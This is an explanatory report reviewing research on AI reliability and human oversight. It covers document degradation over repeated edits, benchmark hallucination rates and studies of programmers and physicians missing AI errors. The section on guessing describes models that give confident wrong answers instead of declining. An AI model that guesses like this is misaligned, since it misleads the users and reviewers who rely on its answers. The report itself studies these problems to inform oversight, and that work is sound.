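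Python programs were the exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better with code and highly structured files than with ordinary prose, possibly because developers can train them on tasks that a program can mark. But the Python scores measure how well a model preserves a program, including any faults it started with, so a model that returned the billing function after ten round trips with the refund fault intact would get full marks.

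### How the losses build up

The three best models kept an average of 75.2 percent after 20 interactions. If each interaction had preserved the same share r of what was left, then r²⁰ = 0.752 and r = 0.986, so each would have lost about 1.4 percent. A reviewer checking a single edit could easily consider that loss negligible.

The same three models lost less per interaction as the runs went on, about 2.5 percent over the first two interactions, 2.0 percent over the first ten and 0.8 percent over the last ten. This may be partly because most environments had fewer than ten edits, so later rounds repeated earlier edits, which could not newly damage entries they had already garbled. Damage still continued in runs of 100 interactions, where GPT 5.4 ended below 60 percent with no sign of levelling off.

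These smooth averages hide sharp losses in individual documents. Critical failures accounted for 86 percent of the content that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost, but occurred in only 38 percent of its runs. Those runs lost an average of roughly 43 points to critical failures, while the remaining documents lost only a few points. Only 6.5 percent of runs had a critical failure by the end of the first round trip, so a user who checked the first edit carefully would usually find nothing seriously wrong, and might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that later edits needed less attention.

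Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the leading ones mostly kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong. A reviewer who counts entries will notice if a ledger has gone from 40 to 37, but not if it still has 40 and three of the amounts are wrong. Comparing the amounts with the original will reveal those errors. The headline of VentureBeat's report on DELEGATE-52 describes them as nearly impossible to catch, but the benchmark had no human reviewers, so it provides no evidence on that point.

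Longer documents fared worse. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent of those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8 percent. Reorganizing a whole document by splitting, merging or classifying its contents did more harm than making local changes to the text.

### What DELEGATE-52 leaves out

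In the benchmark, nobody checks the document between interactions. If a reviewer compared it with the previous version each time and repaired 70 percent of the damage, the average loss per interaction would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4 percent, and the document would end at about 92 percent instead of 75. But the comparison takes time, and much of the appeal of delegating work is not having to spend time on it.

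The score can also miss errors. If a model files a train ticket under food when it splits the ledger, merging the files by date puts the ticket back where it was, so the score doesn't reflect the mistake. A user who wanted the expenses by category would still have received a wrong report. The method also works only for reversible edits, and each instruction contains everything the model needs, whereas real users often explain what they want over several messages.

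Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, losing an average of 6 points more than without them, although GPT 5.4 lost only 3 more. With tools, the models had to handle two to five times as much input text. They also often wrote out whole files themselves when they could have run code, which can move the lines of a ledger without retyping them. The researchers describe their setup as basic, so the result is weak evidence about a product that its developers have tuned for one kind of document.

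Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the researchers, makes the same point more strongly. It calls the benchmark a stress test and notes that products can reduce the damage by checking their own work and using specialized tools, but it gives no scores for such products, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It reports a loss of 19 to 34 percent for strong models, which matches the five best models in the paper, and an average loss of under 1 percent for Python.

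The follow-up has no results for later models either, and by November 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released newer ones. Those models may well do better. The tested version of GPT 5.4 dates from 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, and it scored 71.5 percent compared with GPT-4o's 14.7 percent.

### How often models guess

For invented facts there are figures from late 2026. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and it takes points off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as

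wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is calculated only from questions the model failed to answer correctly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that were false. The rate was 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October it had been 50 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

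Combining these rates with the benchmark's other published scores gives the approximate results for every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and also by far the most wrong ones. Someone who relied on it would have had far fewer gaps to fill, but about one in five of its full answers was false. Reviewers can see where an answer is missing, but they can't spot a wrong answer just by looking at it. Which model is more useful therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

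Real drafts probably contain a smaller share of false statements than the answers to these questions do. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just removed the questions that were too easy for models, so earlier rates are also a poor comparison. The benchmark measures recall, and a system that looks facts up has less need to guess. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers, so even a model with nearly the best recall can guess more often than not when it lacks the answer.

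### Single answers and consistent ones

A reviewer who has seen an AI do a task correctly tends to expect it to do so again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how safe that expectation is with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

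The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Some of that drop comes from repetition alone, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. Likewise, an office that uses an AI for a routine job once a day will see a mistake about once a month if the error rate is 3 percent.

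The questions make models look less reliable on easy tasks than they generally are, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason longer helped much less with images than with text. A reviewer therefore has more reason to check figures that an AI read from a photographed receipt than figures it copied from a typed list.

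Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4 percent. The same model guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Its consistency on easy questions does not predict how it will handle hard ones, and a user who tries it on easy questions first could trust it too much.

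Agents vary in longer work as well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, results varied on 18 percent of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46 percent for the least steady. Improvements on some tasks offset failures on others, so the average score barely changed. An employer who compared only the averages would not see that an agent might fail a task it had completed before.

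## How programmers review code written by AI

Dissanayake and colleagues planted six silent defects, including the refund fault in the billing function, to find out how often programmers catch an agent's mistakes. They logged what each programmer did between receiving the code and handing it over, so they could also see where review failed. Other researchers have tracked reviewers' eye movements, asked programmers to judge rules that an AI wrote about code, and interviewed developers who work with agents every day.

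### Six faults that passed the tests

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a fault that made the supplied checks fail. The order varied between participants. They had to use the agent and get the supplied checks to pass before handing over a function. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. After the first round, they saw the results for their first three functions.

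One participant recorded no activity on a final task, which leaves 71 silent-defect cases.

| What the function does | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Lists who attended each class | Lists a member under only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Reports each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
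| Orders a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totals each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. The other 43, or 61 percent, were escaped errors.

The refund fault was the easiest to catch. The hardest was a single wrong symbol. The code should have merged two classes only if the second started before the first ended, but it also merged them if the second started at the exact minute the first ended. To find the fault, a reviewer had to think of that case.

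The miss rate would have been about 25 percent if all six faults had been like the refund fault, and about 92 percent if all had been like the class fault, so the overall figure is a poor estimate of how much programmers miss in general. The experiment also had unusually many faults, in two of every three functions. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so programmers might do worse at work. But nothing depended on these functions, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

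### Where the checks stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each silent-defect case through a series of stages.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task raised | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
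| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, which brings the total to 28.

Only 6 of the 43 escaped errors got past people who relied on the required check alone. In 23 cases, the largest group, participants checked further but not for any particular problem. For instance, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code without naming a risk. An example that has already passed will pass again, and an agent that misread the requirement when writing the code may misread it again when checking the code.

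In five cases, participants tested for a real risk other than the one that caused the defect. For example, a programmer might test the billing function with a cancelled charge but never with a refund. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Someone might enter a $60 charge and a $60 refund, get 60 back, and assume that was correct. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

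In at least 14 of the 43 cases, the programmer had looked for something specific and still handed over faulty code. Telling these programmers to be more careful might not have helped. The 23 cases of general checking are harder to classify, because a programmer who reruns the supplied example may be saving effort or may not know what else to try.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at finding the defects.

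The researchers identified the stages by interpreting logs and messages. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75 percent of it, so the distinction between a general check and a relevant one is partly a matter of judgement. A participant who silently worked through the refund rule and found nothing wrong would also have left little evidence of doing so.

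### High confidence in faulty code

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the function met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where a silent defect went unfixed, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so their confidence was almost no help in telling whether the defect had been fixed.

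Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when the participant fixed the defect and 3.49 when the participant missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave higher ratings did not generally check more, so the ratings are useful only for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Finding a defect also gives people a good reason to think they were thorough.

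Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of reading for longer. The kind of defect also mattered more than the time spent. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class function, which one in twelve fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing function, which nine in twelve fixed.

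Participants spent 62 percent of the task not typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They may have used those pauses to read the code or think through unusual cases. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore underrate the better ones. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished successful reviews from the others.

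### Accepting a wrong rule

In the billing task, a programmer has to work out what might be wrong before testing it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task that removes much of that difficulty. They showed 86 Python programmers a short function that the programmers could assume was correct, along with an *assertion* that an AI had written about it. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and raises an error if it is not. For the billing function, a correct assertion would check that the total equals approved charges minus refunds. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the much longer code they describe.

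The programmers could tell correct assertions from wrong ones to some degree, accepting 74 percent of the correct ones and 51 percent of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

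Programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Repair time may explain the gap in the experiment with the agent, but it can't explain this one, because nobody had to repair anything. But some of the extra time probably went into confirming a suspicion. In a follow-up, ten developers explained their reasoning aloud. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it would fail, and in most of those cases they already suspected a fault. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong 7 times out of 12.

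Kaufman and colleagues predicted that a good plain-language comment beside the assertion would improve programmers' judgements, but even comments that matched the assertion exactly had no significant benefit. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers judged less accurately than with an exact comment, and were more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). A reviewer who reads an agent's summary of its own change may run a similar risk if the summary leaves something out.

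The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and newer models would presumably write fewer wrong ones. That would affect how often reviewers meet a wrong assertion more than how well they judge it, unless the remaining mistakes are subtler. The experiment also had no assertions written by people, so it can't show whether the programmers deferred to the AI or found it harder to tell that logic is wrong than that it is right.

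### Feedback and visible failures

Participants in the experiment with the agent improved after seeing their first results. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the required test, which over 90 percent did in both rounds. They improved most clearly at recognising a defect when they had evidence that revealed it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

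It is unclear what produced the gain. Every participant received feedback, so Dissanayake and colleagues could not separate its effect from the effect of practice on three tasks. One participant had also concluded from failing a task that "there might be a trap in the questions", which programmers at work have less reason to suspect.

Participants fixed about two-fifths of the silent defects whether these came before or after the visibly faulty function in a round, although the researchers had also expected the visible failure to make people more careful. The timing did seem to matter, however. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time and that one success is enough to reassure them.

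This finding is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people and the statistical test was close to the conventional limit (p = 0.046). Fading alertness also cannot explain the whole drop. If alertness had merely worn off, these six should have returned to the usual rate and fixed four or five of the 11 defects. Instead they did far worse than people who had not yet seen a failure in that round, so something else, possibly chance, must account for the rest of the drop.

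### The same code with and without an AI label

None of these participants reviewed functions written by a person, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more of the same faults in a colleague's code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, to each review four Python files of about 77 lines. The files came from two popular open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written all of the code. The researchers added some faults and labelled certain passages as the output of "CodeForgeAI", a tool they had invented. Each of these passages carried the label for only some participants.

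An eye tracker recorded *fixations*, moments when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds. Reviewers spent longer fixating on a passage when it had the label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a 25-line passage. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for a six-line passage with nested conditions, and made little difference for very short or simple passages.

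The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between fixations. Short jumps usually mean close reading, and long ones mean skimming. The jumps averaged about 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label, so the researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

That conclusion relies on a rough measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a passage line by line twice will fixate for twice as long as in a single reading, with eye jumps of the same length, although most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny. Counting the faults that reviewers found would have been a more direct test, but Khojah and colleagues did not do this, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The study therefore does not show whether the extra 15 seconds led anyone to find another fault.

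The label also included a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first as an explanation. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time using the prompt to understand what the code was for, and a label with only the words "AI-generated" might have had a smaller effect.

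In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 looked for different things in the labelled passages, depending on what they expected. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, and those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. A reviewer who trusts AI might therefore spend extra time on a billing function written by an agent, but use that time to check variable names rather than logic.

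Two other eye-tracking experiments suggest that labels can redirect attention without improving review. Khojah and colleagues describe one by Bertram and colleagues (2020), in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a label attributed a change to a machine. A silent defect passes the tests, so finding it requires attention to the code. In the other experiment, *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed fixes to a Java program, with labels giving each fix's priority and its author's seniority. Students put more visual effort into high-priority fixes and rated them as better, but the label did not affect whether they accepted them. The labels described human authors, so the result is only indirectly relevant to AI.

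### Reviewing other people's code and one's own delegated work

Khojah's reviewers spent extra time on code they believed an AI had written, while Dissanayake's participants were highly confident in work they handed over with most of the agent's silent defects still in it. These findings can both be true, partly because people can look longer without finding a fault. For example, a reviewer could spend 15 more seconds on the class function without considering two classes that both meet at ten o'clock.

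The two groups were also in different situations. Khojah's participants were only reviewing, and the files had been submitted by someone else. They had no tests to rely on, but a highlighted label marked the lines to suspect. Dissanayake's participants had requested the code themselves and wanted to finish the function. They knew without a label that an agent had written it, and a passing check gave them a reason to stop. A programmer at work may be in both situations on the same day, for example when reviewing a colleague's AI-assisted change and later asking an agent for code.

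Researchers would need another experiment to establish whether reviewers miss more errors when AI wrote the code. They would need to show reviewers the same seeded errors labeled as AI-written and as human-written, in work the reviewers had delegated and in work from others, and count how many they caught.

### Working with a person and working with an AI

A small experiment at Saarland University in Germany compared programming in pairs at a shared computer to programming alone with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, 2025). The participants were six pairs and seven individuals, all students with programming experience (Saarland University, *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants*, 2025).

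The researchers divided the sessions into episodes in which someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified each by how it ended. An episode ended in *assimilation* if the person understood what they had learned, and in *trust* if they accepted it without full understanding. Their example of trust is "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." They found that people scrutinized Copilot's suggestions less than a human partner's before accepting them. Sven Apel, who leads the group, attributes this to a degree of complacency.

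The result agrees with that of the experiment with the agent, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The sample of nineteen students is very small, and their version of Copilot ran on Codex, a model from 2021. The categories describe how an exchange ended, not whether the code was right. Two people at one computer also have to talk to each other, so their doubts are easy to record, whereas someone working alone may doubt a suggestion and say nothing. Copilot also sometimes reminded people of details they had overlooked, such as saving changes to a database.

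*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compares the same kind of work with and without a language model, and reports that people check their code at different times. Without AI, participants checked often and briefly, testing each piece as they went. With AI, they finished the earlier stages faster and had more time left to check at the end. Of the 16 who had the AI write the code, 11 used that time to check by hand whether the code was well made and followed the approach they had in mind.

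Most of these people clearly read the code before approving it. But when something goes wrong, someone who checks only at the end has to search the whole program, rather than the few lines written since the last test. Checking that code follows the intended approach may also miss a fault in a detail. For example, an agent can total a member's charges the way the programmer intended but leave out the refunds.

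### Shortcuts in everyday review

Professional developers face larger code changes than the ones in these experiments, and they face them all day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 professional developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

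The programmers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. Very few watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the code, more or less closely depending on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues needed to know exactly how it worked to make decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

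Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing code written by AI agents. Developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looked odd. They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library involved. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

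The refund fault could get past all four. The plan might correctly describe the function as handling refunds, the tests might not include a refund, and the code would look normal to someone skimming it. A developer who did not know the language well would be even less likely to notice the fault. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident if their answers agreed. That can catch random mistakes, but both agents could misunderstand a vague instruction about refunds in the same way.

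The researchers describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can read everything that an agent produces. Developers also told them that agents' code was harder to review than their own because they hadn't written it, and that each correction could change other parts of the program. Someone who asked an agent to fix the refund fault might therefore have to read the whole change again. A developer with a queue of such changes can save a great deal of time by relying on the tests. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that 24.2 percent of the issues they traced to AI code were still in the latest version of the software.

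These interviews can't show how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. The participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies who mostly gave agents small tasks, and they were describing their own habits. Khojah's participants described their reviews as more careful than eye tracking could confirm.

Scientists who write programs for their research rarely have standard procedures or shared tools for verifying code, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), an analysis of 527 written accounts of using AI in research programming. One person may therefore decide alone whether to accept an AI's code. Coding errors had already forced retractions in health care and public policy.

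*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) hypothesizes that automation bias and over-reliance make scientists who don't routinely test or review their code especially likely to rate themselves as highly productive with AI. This would be worrying because scientists who don't test the code see how quickly it is produced but not how often it is wrong.

### The effort of checking

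Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much work checking adds. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's summary of their paper, 60 people did three Python tasks under controlled conditions. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model: suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts. The AI reduced people's workload, made them faster and made their code more correct.

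Stress and fatigue nevertheless rose during the tasks, and the researchers linked part of the rise to what they call *verification load*. They calculated it from failed runs, the time before a program first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. These are signs of difficulty in general, so a programmer struggling to repair a bad draft would score as highly as one carefully checking a good one. Pauses also raise the score, although Dissanayake's participants spent less of their time typing when they caught the fault.

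The effect of AI on workload seems to depend on the task. An AI that writes code saves the programmer from writing it, but programmers who ask an AI to explain code still have to read it unless they take the explanation on trust. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers had to understand existing code, and AI assistance increased their workload at every program size and experience level. They had to read the code and also compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. Since reviewing is mostly reading, asking an AI to explain a change may not reduce a reviewer's workload.

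Over time, reviewing AI-written code takes up more of a programmer's day. Developers surveyed twice for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reported a shift from writing code towards supervising and verifying it. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) went through the AI's output line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and also felt pressure to produce more because the AI made it possible. If programmers spend the time they save on writing more software, they will have more code to review and no extra time to review it.

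## How physicians check AI, and how AI checks physicians

Doctors are taking on the same kind of review work as programmers. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing what an AI produces, such as a flag on a scan or a draft message to a patient. Some clinics have reversed the roles, so that the clinician decides and an AI looks for mistakes. Trials seem to favour this second arrangement. Physicians missed many of an AI's errors, while clinicians whose work an AI checked made fewer errors. But the trials also differed in the task, the AI's error rate and the comparison used.

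### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), later published in *NEJM AI*, reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could use conventional reference materials and, if they wished, read ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

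Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, while those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

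The two average scores are 11.6 points apart, but the researchers report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). An adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. With only 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily end up with more of the stronger physicians by chance. For example, if the physicians with the flawed advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher than the others, the advice must have lowered their average by 14.0 points to leave them 11.6 points behind.

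The average understates the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

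No group in this trial worked without AI, so it shows that physicians diagnose worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice. Other trials have conflicting results on whether physicians do better without AI advice. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports a separate trial in which 58 physicians averaged 71 percent with GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT recommendations, and 43 percent with conventional resources. If AI advice normally adds 28 points, a wrong recommendation that lowers scores by 28 points leaves physicians about where they would have been without AI.

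*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial with a very different result. Fifty physicians had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. If advice normally adds only 2 points, physicians who lose 28 score much lower than they would have without the AI. The physicians and cases differed between trials, so neither baseline fits Qazi's participants exactly.

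Sánchez also points out that the trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it. The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of an additional safeguard.

### Eighteen messages to patients

Physicians in Qazi's trial had to write their own answers, but a physician who gets a finished draft can send it as is. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that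 treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least four others edited each one but left the error in. An edited message therefore isn't good evidence that someone checked its medical content.

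Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent said the drafts were safe to use.

The sample is so small that if 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies without AI. Two of the errors were failures to recognise an emergency from a patient's description, and a physician working without AI could also miss those signs. The experiment shows that these physicians often failed to correct the drafts, but it doesn't show how many more dangerous replies patients would get if physicians used such drafts.

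Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since every physician saw the same high share of flawed drafts, more than one in five. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as they did in the search experiments, physicians using an AI that makes fewer mistakes might catch an even smaller share of them.

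### How much work a draft saves

Physicians have less reason to use drafts if careful review takes as long as writing. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this at Dartmouth using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. They used 144,000 of these to train models, so the evaluation itself covered a much smaller set of messages. For each message, software compared an AI's draft with a reply that a clinician had written and counted the sentences in common (M), those a clinician would have to add (A) and those a clinician would have to delete (D). The score was

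2M / (2M + A + D).

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the AI's draft has six, and they share one. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete five, so the score is 2/10, or 20 percent. The researchers interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, and their two best models scored 25 and 26 percent.

This reduction is smaller than it sounds. In the example, the clinician makes eight changes rather than the ten it would take to delete the whole draft and write a new reply. Without a draft, the clinician would have had only four sentences to write. The draft might still help, because reading and deleting a sentence takes less time than writing one, but the score can't show whether it does.

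Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend more time editing a reply than they would spend writing it. The study did not test this, since no clinician edited any of the drafts. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues report saving about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians have to edit less than 30 percent of the text.

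A draft can score low without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that reply scored only 24 percent. The best models' drafts were thus about as close to a particular clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been. Physicians may therefore spend much of their time editing drafts to suit their own preferences, which leaves less time to look for errors.

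Some differences were more systematic. The table shows how often replies contained various elements, with averages for three small models that the researchers had not adapted to the task.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Unadapted models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
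| Empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models usually gave an answer where a clinician might have asked a question first. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who looked only for false statements could easily have approved the draft, because the problem was a missing question.

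### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, an AI system called AI Consult checks clinicians' work as they fill in the medical record. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. After checking the officer's notes, the system shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The officer can ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, though the officer doesn't have to change the decision.

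NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which an AI check on a clinician worked well. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

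*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the study existed, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult.

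The study also reports that the warnings prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits and one treatment error every 14. Together, these figures imply that the warnings reduced diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 55 to 48 percent, so most errors still occurred.

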